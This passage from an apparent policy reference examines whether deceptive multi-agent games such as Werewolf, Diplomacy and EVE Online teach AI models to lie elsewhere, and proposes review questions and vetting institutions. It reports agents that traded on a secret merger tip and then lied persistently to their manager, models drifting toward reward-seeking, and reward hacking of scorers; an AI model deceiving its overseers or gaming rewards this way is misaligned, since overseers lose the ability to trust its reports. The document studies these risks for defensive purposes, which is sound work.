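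In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

Honesty training has also carried over to a multi-agent environment. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated an investment firm where three agents gathered information, recommended trades and made decisions. The agents received a secret tip about a merger, which they could not legally use. No prompt told them to trade on it or hide it. Across seven models, the teams traded on the tip in 68% of runs. In 62% of runs, they gave their manager a false explanation and stuck to it when the manager asked directly.

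Onyame and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. The rate of persistent deception fell from 62% to 30%. Most of this improvement seems to have come from a drop in illegal trading, from 68% to 37%, which left less to hide. Among teams that did trade on the tip, the share that kept lying fell from about 91% to about 81%. Some of the honesty examples also taught models to admit earlier dishonesty when questioned, which is close to what the manager's question tested. The result is still encouraging, but the new task was more similar to the training than the different setting suggests.

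These studies make it more plausible that a well-designed cooperative game could improve a model's conduct elsewhere. They don't show that one would, because the researchers rewarded or demonstrated honesty itself. A selfish agent that keeps a contract to avoid a penalty might learn only to avoid penalties.

### How other environments affect the lesson

Developers rarely train a general-purpose assistant on one game. They combine many environments, and the combination may decide which habits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes in a population. In its usual form,

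$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ measures the trait, $w$ is reproductive success and a bar means an average. The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if it tends to accompany success. The second covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. In AI training, the model's answers take the place of organisms and reward takes the place of reproductive success.

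Suppose a wolf lies in 20% of its games, and wins 60% of those and 40% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 44%. If training copied each game in proportion to its reward, lies would appear in 0.12/0.44, or about 27%, of the copies. The same calculation applies to anything else that accompanies winning, such as a confident tone, even if it didn't cause the win.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to mathematics problems and tracked patterns in its internal activity. A pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker, but did not reliably predict by how much. This supports the idea that training can select for traits nobody meant to reward, but it is much weaker evidence about something as complicated as a willingness to deceive.

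Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI companies and safety groups introduce trait selection decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). This framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking means working out what the scorer rewards and doing that, regardless of what the user wants. An earlier mathematical model, in *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

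Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training games. If all of them are Werewolf, a trick that works only in Werewolf can earn rewards in every game. If the developer divides them evenly among 100 environments, the trick is useful in only 10 games, but reward-seeking can still help in all of them. Variety should therefore make a narrow Werewolf habit less likely to dominate, but it may strengthen the more worrying habit of being honest or lying depending on which earns more reward. Adding a hundred honest environments to one deceptive game might not cancel out the game's effect, because the combination still rewards a model that can distinguish the deceptive game from the honest environments.

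The evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 that their scorer and another authority, such as their users, wanted different things. Versions that had gone through more reinforcement learning more often did what the scorer wanted. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This result suggests that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but it doesn't refute the theory, because the two models' training may have differed in length or variety.

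### An experiment to settle the question

To find out whether a deceptive game affects a model's conduct elsewhere, researchers should train copies of the same model in two environments that differ only in whether they reward deception. Jose and Stastny's original and repaired coding environments are close to such a pair, but their model cheated on a test, which did not require it to mislead another player.

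Zaman and colleagues' bargaining environment would be a good starting point. Two players divide 100 tokens. Each has a private valuation and publicly states a figure, and the tokens are split in proportion to the stated figures. If both truthfully state 10, each gets 50 tokens. If one states 90 instead, it gets 90 tokens. They set the penalty for misstatement at 0, 80 or 250. Lying is profitable with no penalty and can't be worthwhile at 250, because there are only 100 tokens to win. Five of the six models lied less as the penalty rose, while Llama's behavior hardly changed.

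Researchers could train some copies of a model with no penalty for lying and others with a penalty of 250. Both versions should use identical instructions and the same fixed models as partners, because partners that learned would become more suspicious in the version with more lying. Announcing a large penalty in the prompt would also tell the model that lying was wrong, which would mix up the effects of incentives and framing. The software could instead subtract the penalty without announcing it, so that the model discovered it through training.

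A second comparison would then test the framing directly. Half the copies in each version would also read that misstating a valuation is an accepted move in this game. Suppose the researchers later checked how often each group lied about unrelated work, with these invented results:

| Training version | No comment on lying | Lying described as an accepted move |
|---|---|---|
| Lying pays | 12% | 6% |
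| Lying doesn't pay | 5% | 5% |

Without a comment on lying, the incentive would have added 7 percentage points of deception. With permission to lie, it would have added only 1, so the permission would have prevented most of the transfer. The researchers would also need a group of models that received the same amount of training on ordinary tasks. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the deceptive version had made models less honest or the other version had made them more honest, which OpenAI's results suggest is possible.

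The tests should include new bargaining problems, then different negotiations and hidden-role games, and then unrelated work such as reporting honestly on a failed programming task. Some, but not all, of the unrelated tasks should resemble the training game, in case the model has learned to deceive only in certain contexts. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with the game as a small part of a larger training programme, since that is how a developer would probably use it.

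Each group would need several training runs, since even Jose and Stastny's five runs without the synthetic documents ended with quite different scores. With four runs in each of two groups, the chance that a particular group gets the four highest scores by luck is 1 in 70. Finding no transfer in a small model after brief training would not show that the game is safe for training a much larger one. If lying increased only in other negotiations, the game, though obviously artificial, would be a modest concern for a coding assistant and a serious one for a sales agent. If lying also increased in reports on failed programming tasks, the game would be a concern for both.

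## What a reviewer should ask, and whether reviewers would agree

Training copies of a model in two matched environments would show whether a game makes models more deceptive elsewhere, but few developers will wait for that experiment before publishing one. A reviewer needs questions that people can answer sooner. The form below is original to this reference and draws on dual-use review in biology, the DRL proposal and the experiments with games. No institution uses it, and nobody has tested it.

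1. Does deception pay more than cooperation?
2. Whom do the agents deceive: other models, people who have agreed to play on those terms, or people who don't know what they are dealing with?
3. Do the agents deceive in free language, about realistic matters?
4. Can other people use the environment for training, or only for testing?
5. What would release add to what is already public?
6. Do detection tools come with the environment?
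7. Would altered rules serve the same purpose?

### Why ask these, and what would answer them

Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so the form would begin with the developer reporting the gain from deception and the gain from cooperation against several partner pools. If lying adds 1 point to what an honest agent can earn, and honest talk adds 10 to what a silent agent can earn, a model can raise its score far more by learning to talk honestly than by learning to lie. The developer should also report what happens to the other players, because both gains measure only the agent's own score.

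The question about victims separates harm done during the research from harm that might follow later. A lie told to a program hurts nobody at the time. People can agree to a game of bluffing, but Cicero's opponents had not agreed to negotiate with a machine. A reviewer could usually check what participants agreed to by reading the invitation and consent form. A game played only by models can still lead to harm later, because skills learned on simulated people can work on real ones, as El and Zou found with sales pitches.

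Free language matters because a model can reuse it outside the game. A reviewer could check this with little effort by removing the game's vocabulary from a sample of messages and asking readers where else the messages would work. For example, "another buyer has already offered more" is useful in any sale, while "I saw her near the body" is useful in few places.

Whether outsiders can train on an environment depends on what the developer hands over. Anyone who has the code and the scoring can run thousands of games and reward a model for winning. A licence that forbids training offers little protection because violations are hard to detect. The developer can instead run the games on its own servers and return only a rating. Even then, a company could submit fifty versions of a model and release the one that lies best, so the developer would have to limit submissions.

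Asking what release adds keeps a reviewer from restricting what anyone can already get. The evidence would be a search for similar public games and an estimate of how long a competent programmer would need to rebuild this one. A game that could be rebuilt in a week isn't worth restricting, but a large collection of transcripts from the most successful liars, or a model trained on them, could be.

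The form includes detection tools because DRL's best idea was to make people who build deceivers build defences too. A reviewer should ask how well the detector performs, at a stated false-alarm rate, on games its developers did not use to build it. The test should include misleading truths as well as false statements. Developers may have to keep part of a detector private, since a model could learn to evade a public one.

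The last question comes almost directly from biology, where part of the 2017 review of enhanced pathogens was checking whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. A game's developer could run a trial with fines for lies, partners that retaliate, or shared rewards, and check whether the results still measure what they care about.

### The possible verdicts

| Verdict | What outsiders receive | When it fits |
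|---|---|---|
| Release | The whole package | Lying adds little to the score, or the package adds little to what is public |
| Release with changed rules | A version with altered scoring, partners or notices to players | The altered version still serves the developer's purpose |
| Testing access only | Ratings from games on the developer's servers | Testers need the original rules, but the scores or transcripts would help to train liars |
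| Hold back | A general description of the findings | The method would work on real people as it stands, and no good defence exists |

The form has no total score, which avoids the drawbacks of both averaging and DRL's highest-score rule. A reviewer would instead write down which answer decided the verdict, so that others can dispute it. Different parts of one package can receive different verdicts.

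### Werewolf

Suppose a reviewer had examined Google's version of Werewolf before it joined Game Arena. The wolves can hardly win without misleading the village, so they clearly gain from deception. We don't know how much they gain, because ratings by role don't compare them with wolves that must be honest. The villagers gain a lot from cooperating, since they depend on what the Seer tells them.

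Most of the other answers are reassuring. All the players are models. They talk freely, but mainly about who is a wolf. However, accusing an innocent person and casting doubt on a witness are also useful outside the game. Outsiders can train on the published code, but they could already train on earlier versions of Werewolf, and several research groups have.

The package is weaker on detection. Kelly reports that the leading models noticed when a player's public claims didn't match its votes, a useful skill for a villager. But the leaderboard ranks models by wins, and a model that wins as a villager doesn't give anyone else a way to detect lies. Google could easily improve this by marking which statements were false, since the software has every player's role.

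Altering the rules would defeat the purpose of studying deception, because Werewolf barely works as a game if the wolves must tell the truth. But altered rules would suit Kelly's other purpose, which is to test the communication and negotiation skills of business assistants. A bargaining game with enforceable promises seems a better choice for that.

The verdict is to release the game, because withholding code that others can easily rebuild would achieve very little. Transcripts deserve more caution. A few hundred ordinary games would help people who study lying, but a large set of only the games won by the best wolves would mostly help someone who wanted to train a model to play a wolf. A reviewer could reasonably limit access to that set to testing.

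### Diplomacy

An online version of Diplomacy with free chat and a mixture of people and AI agents, like the one Cicero joined, is harder to judge because so much depends on who is playing. In Kramár and colleagues' experiment, breaking agreements gave players a large advantage only when their opponents didn't retaliate. A reviewer could therefore give the same game a good or a bad answer to the first question, depending on the partners that come with it.

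Conversation in Diplomacy is also closer to ordinary life than conversation in Werewolf. Players offer alliances, promise support and make excuses when they break their word. Cicero's excuse about a phone call would also have worked in an ordinary online chat.

Deception is easier to detect in Diplomacy than in most games, because researchers can compare a promise with the move that followed. Wongkamjan and colleagues have already built a lie detector for the game.

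The rules of Diplomacy have been public for decades, and other researchers have run Cicero themselves, so withholding another copy of the game would be pointless. But Welfare Diplomacy shows that changing the rules is a realistic option. Its peaceful players were easy to exploit, so a training version should include an occasional traitor and some partners that punish betrayal.

For training, the verdict is to release Diplomacy with changed rules. The developer would supply retaliating partners as the default and tell human players that some opponents are machines. Researchers who want to measure betrayal could use the ordinary rules if they kept the results out of training. A determined developer could still switch off the retaliating partners, but most people who download software probably keep the default settings.

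### What EVE Online allows

EVE Online is a space game, launched in 2003, in which thousands of players share one universe. They trade, form alliances and fight wars that can last for months. Its owner, the Icelandic studio Fenris Creations (formerly CCP Games), became independent in May 2026. In announcing this, the studio also described a research partnership with Google DeepMind and said that Google had taken a minority stake (Fenris Creations, 2026).

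EVE Online tolerates far more deceit than most games. According to its *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events*, "scamming, confidence tricks and theft are permitted", but anyone who uses a charity as a front may lose their account. EVE University, a player-run wiki, lists other exceptions. Players may not impersonate one another, take advantage of newcomers in designated starter areas, commit fraud when selling a character, or cheat someone out of real-life assets. The support team can do nothing for victims of ordinary scams, according to a note from the game's website quoted by Kotaku. The note defines a scam as exploiting a player's misplaced trust, confusion or ignorance.

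One popular scam is a promise to double any money a player sends. The scammer may keep the promise for small amounts and then pocket a large one. A PC Gamer writer set out to lose money this way for the article *Risk = ISK*, but gained 110 million ISK, the game's currency, on the first attempt. Paying out can be profitable. Suppose a scammer doubles every first payment of 10 million ISK, at a cost of 10 million each, and keeps any later payment. If returning customers send 100 million each, the scheme makes a profit once more than one customer in ten comes back. The scammer could keep most promises, so a reviewer who counted broken ones would underestimate the deception, as with the Diplomacy agent that waited for a safe moment to cheat.

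Other scams use contracts that differ from their advertisements. The software enforces a contract's terms exactly, but lets whoever creates it choose any title. A contract may be titled as an offer of 890 million ISK for one valuable item but require two. In another scam, the seller advertises three cheap ships, but an accomplice has already taken two and the third costs ten times as much. The seller hopes that a disappointed buyer will hurry and miss the extra zero.

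Enforceable contracts also make honest trade possible between strangers, so both gains could be large in EVE. Betrayal is part of the game's appeal. In Hilmar (2026), *A New Era*, a letter to players, Fenris's chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, lists scams among the things that make EVE unusual and the players' betrayals among the things that make its universe endure.

### What the partnership has said about safeguards

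*From Atari to EVE Online* (August 2026), by Alexandre Moufarek and Adrian Bolton of Google DeepMind, sets out a plan in stages. Research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game, to study how people and agents can coexist. The company would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only when their capabilities are "mature". Hilmar Pétursson also assured players that the initial research would have no connection to the live server.

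These are sensible protections for the players, who can't lose ships to agents on a server they never visit, but they don't address what the agents learn. Moufarek and Bolton list negotiation, competition and cooperation among the skills they want to study, but don't mention deception or any safeguard against it. Google DeepMind may have safeguards that it hasn't described. In May, Hilmar Pétursson told the magazine Edge that "we have to figure out the boundaries" and that he expected the collaboration to produce published papers (Garratt, 2026, *For all humanity*).

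It is also unclear how much the project involves training. Fenris's announcement refers to testing and evaluating models, but in it Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, calls games "the perfect training ground" for AI. PocketGamer.biz's *In the Hot Seat* reports that the company is training AI inside the offline copy. The Tom's Hardware headline *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions* suggests that the training will use records of human play. That would matter a great deal, because those records would presumably include successful scams.

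An agent will very likely learn something in the game, because one of Moufarek and Bolton's aims is to study continual learning, which means acquiring new skills without losing old ones. They also hope to apply what they learn in games to real problems. But an agent can learn by keeping notes while the underlying model stays the same, and nothing public shows whether the results will reach a model that Google releases.

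### A provisional verdict on the offline copy

A reviewer would need several facts about the offline copy that are not public:

- what earns an agent a reward;
- who the other players are;
- whether EVE's usual tolerance of scams applies;
- whether scores or transcripts will go into training general-purpose models;
- whether anyone tests the agents for deception, inside or outside the game.

Who the other players are may matter most. An agent that trades only with simple programs that ignore messages can gain nothing from deceptive messages, whatever the rules allow. The gain could be large when hundreds of language models trade with one another, particularly if they accept false claims as readily as the model that accepted that scissors beat rock.

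Much of the research could probably be done under altered rules. The software could write each contract's title from its actual terms, which would remove a whole family of scams without reducing the need for long-term planning or memory. The studio has banned individual scams before. EVE Online's *Notice concerning scams citing the wallet API* banned tricks that used fabricated payment data, after victims concluded that the game was broken and contacted customer support.

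Some of these skills don't need rivals. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon worked together for just over a day to complete the building and survival game Minecraft. They wrote 2,783 small programs along the way, at a cost of about $520. This is good evidence that researchers can study long projects and teamwork in an environment where nobody benefits from lying. But Minecraft is a poor substitute for EVE for studying negotiation between groups that want different things, which is one of EVE's main attractions.

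Based on public information, the offline copy should get testing access only. Google DeepMind could let agents play and learn there, but would keep the agents, scores and transcripts out of any model it releases until it had measured both gains. This may be too strict, since the offline copy might contain nobody an agent could gain by cheating. But Google DeepMind already has the missing facts or can easily collect them, so the verdict need not last long.

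EVE Frontier would need its own review, because people will be playing it. Garratt describes it as an open platform where outsiders can add features without the studio's permission, so the rules may change after a reviewer approves them. Its economy uses a blockchain and is open to the outside world, which could make in-game losses easier to measure in real money. A reviewer should at least ask whether players will know which characters are AI agents.

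The live game's rule against automated play could serve as a checkpoint. EVE Online's *Team Security* (2022) sets a three-day ban for a first offence and a permanent ban for a second. An AI agent would presumably need an exemption, and Fenris could attach conditions to it.

### When experts rated the same biology projects

Another reviewer might read the same facts about EVE and approve everything, or nothing. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) measured how far dual-use reviewers disagree in biology, by asking 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects each. The projects came from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. American rules didn't require a review of any of them, because they involved no listed agents or experiments, so the reviewers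 had to rely on judgement, as reviewers of games would.

For each project, 8 to 11 experts read four to eight pages of background and answered questions, adapted from the government's 2014 guide for universities, about possible harms and benefits. They rated the overall risk from 1 to 5, then considered eight precautions, ranging from managing communications to stopping the project.

On two of the four projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five levels. Their estimates of how much synthetic biology has dual-use potential ranged from 3% to 100%. Greene and colleagues had expected experts to agree with one another more than students did, because experts share a body of knowledge, but found no evidence that they did. On average, the experts rated the projects as less risky than the students did (2.32 versus 2.93).

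Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed, on average, on about 60% of the precautions, only slightly more than would be expected by chance. The experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight precautions, or about 30%. Two people picking precautions at random at that rate would agree about 58% of the time (9% where both say yes and 49% where both say no). The experts agreed more often about modifying or stopping a project (81%), largely because few of them recommended either. They agreed on the six milder precautions 53% of the time.

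Some did want to stop a project. Two of eight experts would have stopped one on insect vectors, which are insects that carry an organism from host to host, and one of eight would have stopped one on psilocybin, a hallucinogenic drug. If these experts were typical, the chance that a panel of five, the smallest that American rules allow, would include nobody who wanted to stop the project is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{8}\right)^5 \approx 24\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(1-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^5 \approx 51\%$$

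for the insect and psilocybin projects respectively. Whether a panel even discusses stopping could therefore depend on who happens to be on it. Larger panels are an expensive remedy. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such critic, a university would need 11 reviewers for the insect project and 23 for the psilocybin project.

Answering the guide's questions didn't help much either. The students rated each project's risk before and after answering them, and their average rating hardly changed. Individual students may have changed their ratings in opposite directions, and the experts didn't take this test. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that seven good questions would be enough to make reviewers agree.

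The study probably exaggerates disagreement in ordinary reviews. Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, and participants worked alone and couldn't ask the project teams for missing information. The samples were also small. But a new bargaining game would often be a borderline case too, and the researchers reduced the answers about precautions to yes or no, which may have hidden some disagreement.

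### Would measurement bring reviewers together?

If reviewers of games measured the incentive to deceive, they would have a basis for agreement that the biologists lacked. Two people who run the same code with the same partners should measure nearly the same gain from deception, whatever they think about AI. They would still have to agree on the partners, which they could do by using a few standard partner pools for every game.

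They would also need a common unit, since a point in one game is not worth a point in another. One option is to divide the gain from deception by the best honest score. In the earlier example of the seller, lying to trusting buyers adds 100% to what an honest seller earns. If breaking agreements in Diplomacy raises a player's share of wins from a seventh to a third, it adds about 133%. (The measure fails when an honest player earns nothing, so reviewers would need the raw scores as well.)

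Reviewers can't use numerical scores to settle disagreements about what counts as a problem. The experts gave the psilocybin project an average risk of 1.80, while the students gave it 3.50. Greene and colleagues suspect that the groups disagreed about whether making illegal drugs is a dual-use problem, and suggest that clearer instructions could fix this. Reviewers of games could similarly disagree about whether evasive talk is deception. Someone who counted only false statements would have missed most of the deception in Milkowski and Weninger's games of Among Us. The form therefore needs to define deception before reviewers try to measure it.

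With a definition and standard partners, reviewers should mostly agree about whether agents benefit from lying. They should also agree about who the agents deceive, whether outsiders can train on the package and whether it includes a detector, because the developer can document these facts. Three of the other answers would still depend on judgement. Reviewers may disagree about whether a bargaining game is realistic. They can agree that similar code is public and still disagree about how much a new set of transcripts adds. Whether altered rules serve the same purpose depends on the purpose, and developers often have more than one.

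The verdict also depends on how much incentive to deceive a reviewer will accept. Greene and colleagues discuss a similar problem in biology, where reviewers differ in the risk they will accept on the public's behalf. They point to American nuclear regulation, which sets a cautious limit that almost everyone would accept and then requires the precautions needed to stay below it. They concede that dual-use harm is much harder to model than a reactor accident. Harm from games is harder still to model, because nobody knows how a gain inside a game translates into lies outside it. A fixed limit would make verdicts more consistent, but if it were set in the wrong place, reviewers could all apply it correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

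Greene and colleagues' advice on running a panel would be easier to adopt. Each member should form a view privately and present it in full before any discussion, so that confident or senior members don't sway the rest. Reviewers should write down what harm they expect and how it would happen, instead of giving only a number. For EVE, one reviewer might fear that a scamming habit will spread to a shopping assistant, while another worries about harm to players in EVE Frontier. Both might rate the risk as 4, but the two harms would need different precautions. Panels should also pass on important considerations from earlier cases and turn points of agreement into standing rules, which would save later reviewers time.

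To test whether measurement helps reviewers agree, researchers could send two groups the same descriptions of ten environments, give only one group the measured gains, and compare how widely the verdicts vary in each group. Such a trial would probably need more than 67 people, because Greene and colleagues' sample could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 points or more between the experts' and students' average ratings on the five-point scale.

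Reviewers can sometimes act without agreeing about the danger. Greene and colleagues point out that when a precaution takes little money or effort, people can adopt it without first settling how large the risk is. Several precautions for games meet this condition. A developer can tell human players that they are dealing with an AI, make retaliating partners the default, and label false statements in its transcripts. Reviewers who disagree about whether Diplomacy is dangerous could still ask for all of these.

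## Who could vet environments

A developer can easily tell players that an opponent is a machine, but someone has to ask for this and be able to insist on it. Six kinds of institution could do this, and they would see an environment at very different times.

| Institution | When it could act | What it could see | What it could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funders | Before the work starts | The research plan | Refusing or delaying a grant |
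| Conferences | After the work is finished | The paper and any attached code | Refusing to publish |
| Hosting platforms and vendors | At upload or sale | The code and the scoring | Refusing, labelling or removing an environment |
| AI developers | Before and during training | Everything, including what the model learned | Changing an environment or leaving it out |
| Outside auditors | Usually around a model's release | Whatever the developer shows them | Public criticism, or more if a law backs them |
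| Governments | Mostly once a product is on sale | Whatever the law lets them demand | Fines and bans |

### Research funders

Few universities have a committee that would look at a new Werewolf environment. American institutional review boards protect people who take part in studies, and under federal rules they should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. If only language models play the game, the study has no human participants for a board to protect.

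Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover projects like this. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how their design will limit those risks. The institute first chooses, on merit, which proposals it would like to fund. At least two academics then read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from a contrasting field. They comment on it and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The rating helps the panel decide which projects to discuss, and the applicants never see it. If the panel is worried, the applicants must answer its comments before the institute releases the money. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

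Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that in its first year the panel sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once, but eventually supported all 41. Among the small-grant researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. About a third didn't answer, and a few researchers said they had applied to this programme because it had a review, so researchers elsewhere would probably be less enthusiastic.

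Some changes were substantial. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers. Other changes were modest. A team working on workplace stress sensors, which a bad employer could use for surveillance, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That may influence other engineers, but it doesn't bind anyone who builds the sensor.

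The panel was also fairly lenient about misuse. One team wanted to train models on satellite images for environmental work, and argued that authoritarian states could already gather the data they needed for mass surveillance. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption and suggested further precautions, but didn't require a reply. A games developer could make the same argument about Werewolf, and it would be a good one, but it would be much weaker for a large set of transcripts from winning werewolf players.

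Misuse has been one of the panel's most common concerns since its first year. Stanford HAI (2024), in a submission to the US National Science Foundation, reports that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, and that misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects. In one project, researchers planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and realised while filling in the form that their tool could also help someone design poisons. The panel wanted stronger precautions than they had offered. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began developing its own. A panel that received its first proposal for a bargaining game would be in a similar position, and would need something like the seven screening questions before it could ask for anything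 specific.

Applicants also have to be willing to name the danger. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders mostly ask about public benefit on their forms, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. Stanford's early applicants named risks but argued that the risks were unlikely, so the university began requiring concrete measures to address them. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, applicants filled in an ethics checklist, but every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics review whatever they had ticked, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. At least two outside experts did the full screening, although staff at one of the programme's funding bodies could first decide that a proposal didn't need it.

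A funder is well placed to review a game because it can do so before the scoring is written. It could make part of the grant depend on the team measuring how much players gain from deception, and ask the team to change the rules if the gain is large. But funders have influence only over people who need their money. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That is about fifteen times the funding Stanford's panel had reviewed in its first five years.

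### Conferences

The main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, ask authors about ethics and let reviewers flag papers that worry them. After such flags in 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers on condition that the authors make changes and rejected one on ethical grounds.

Flags seem to have much less effect on papers that the conference rejects. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) starts from 47,893 submissions to ICLR, of which reviewers had flagged 2,498. Most of the flagged papers were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers found later public versions of 446 of these. In 217, nothing relevant to the flag had changed. In another 153, the authors had mainly rewritten their discussion of the problem. Only 76 (17%) had changed the methods or procedures that the reviewer objected to, for example by removing personal identifiers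 or limiting access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern behind a concession, so the next conference's reviewers could easily miss it.

The study leaves out accepted papers, over which a conference has the most power, and it can't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Both omissions could make flags look less effective than they are. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

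Timing is a more basic problem for games. By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually finished the environment and often published the code, and rejecting the paper doesn't withdraw the code. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language researchers, who said they thought about misuse mainly while choosing a project and writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors should confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences should require a short ethics submission before the full paper. The early submission would help more with games, because a team could still change the scoring. Neither measure would affect a company that doesn't want to publish.

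### Who supplies training environments

Most environments used to train leading models never appear at a conference. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers to find out where the environments come from. Many come from specialised startups. Companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments as well. AI developers also build their own, and seem to be building more than before. Software companies probably help build environments around their own products.

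Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and a single task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. A buyer can pay four or five times the usual price for exclusive use, so that no other customer sees the environment.

Coding and office work dominate the market for environments, and an office simulation can reward lying. An agent that negotiates with a supplier may get a better price by inventing a rival offer, and an agent that reports to a manager may score better by hiding a mistake. A reviewer who searched only for social deduction games would therefore miss most of the relevant environments.

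Buyers already check environments for reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to it the most important sign of quality. One of them explained that a high reward must mean the model "actually solved" the task. This check would catch an agent that claimed to have filed a report when it hadn't. It would miss an agent that invented a rival offer to get a lower price, because the agent really did get that price. A review for deception would also have to check how the agent succeeded.

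Vendors could ask that question before a sale, but they know little about what happens afterwards. Customers mainly use environments for reinforcement learning, but one founder found it hard to say how much of the use was for this and how much was to produce examples for a model to imitate. A vendor's promise that an environment is "for testing only" would therefore be unreliable unless the contract gave the vendor the right to check how the customer used it.

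### What the open platforms check

Anyone can download an environment from an open platform. The largest collection may be the one built on OpenEnv, a system for sharing environments that Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, launched in October 2025. It has grown to more than 4,000 environments. According to Hugging Face's instructions, a developer can publish an environment with one command. The software checks that the necessary files exist and that the configuration is valid. Another command lets a different user copy the environment to their own account, where it would remain even if the original were removed.

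After publication, Hugging Face relies largely on its users to report problems. Anyone can report a project for an ethical or legal problem, which opens a public discussion, according to its *Moderation* page. Users can spot a fake nude much more easily than a scoring rule that favours false promises, and even obvious abuses have been hard to control. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked how Hugging Face had reviewed image-editing apps before they went public on its site. She cited a study of nearly 500 hosted apps that found any sign of output moderation in only 3%. The company had reportedly said it couldn't technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. When journalists sent it a list of models for making sexual deepfakes, it removed some but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging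 Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

Hugging Face bans "intentionally deceptive" content such as scams and disinformation, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But a Werewolf environment contains no scam, and a moderator would have to interpret the rule very broadly to cover what a model might learn from it.

Other platforms have people do some of the checks. Prime Intellect, which runs an exchange called the Environments Hub, pays outsiders to build environments. Its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports that the company gathered more than 400 environments in two months and reviewed over 80. It offers $100 to $500 for simple jobs and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for hard ones. Anyone who rebuilds an established benchmark for the larger sums must reproduce its known scores. Prime Intellect has also used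 the community's environments to train its own model, INTELLECT-3. The company's documentation describes training environments and tests of agents as "basically the same thing", and the company would like developers to stop treating them separately. A platform like this therefore can't easily keep a deception benchmark out of training.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has an employee review each environment that outsiders contribute to its collection. According to *New Environment*, the reviewer examines the environment's description, its components, a test of its scoring program and its licences. If the contribution changes how an agent or environment behaves, the contributor must also run at least one episode with a model and inspect the result. The description must state the range of possible rewards and whether a higher reward is better. NVIDIA could add a field for the gain from deception, but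 contributors can't add one themselves, because the software rejects any field that isn't on its list.

OpenEnv may soon have stricter checks. *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, by the contributors zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, proposes that an environment should count as high quality only if it runs well at scale, is secure, teaches a model something and isn't prone to reward hacking. Most of its 11 automatic tests check how the software is packaged, and none checks for reward hacking. One test trains a known model for about 500 steps to see whether it learns anything. In a multi-agent environment, the platform could save the model's messages from the start and end of that run and compare how many were false. This would take little extra work and would flag an environment that quickly teaches a model to lie, though 500 steps may be too few to reveal subtler tactics.

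OpenEnv's catalogue already includes a more direct example. Hugging Face's *Environments* page describes Sophistry Bench Sprint, in which a model must defend whatever answer it is given. The scoring has a deliberate flaw that favours responses with exactly eight marked claims. Four extra measurements detect models that exploit the format, but don't count towards the score. Developers of bargaining games could likewise count false statements without including the count in the reward, so the model would have no direct incentive to evade it.

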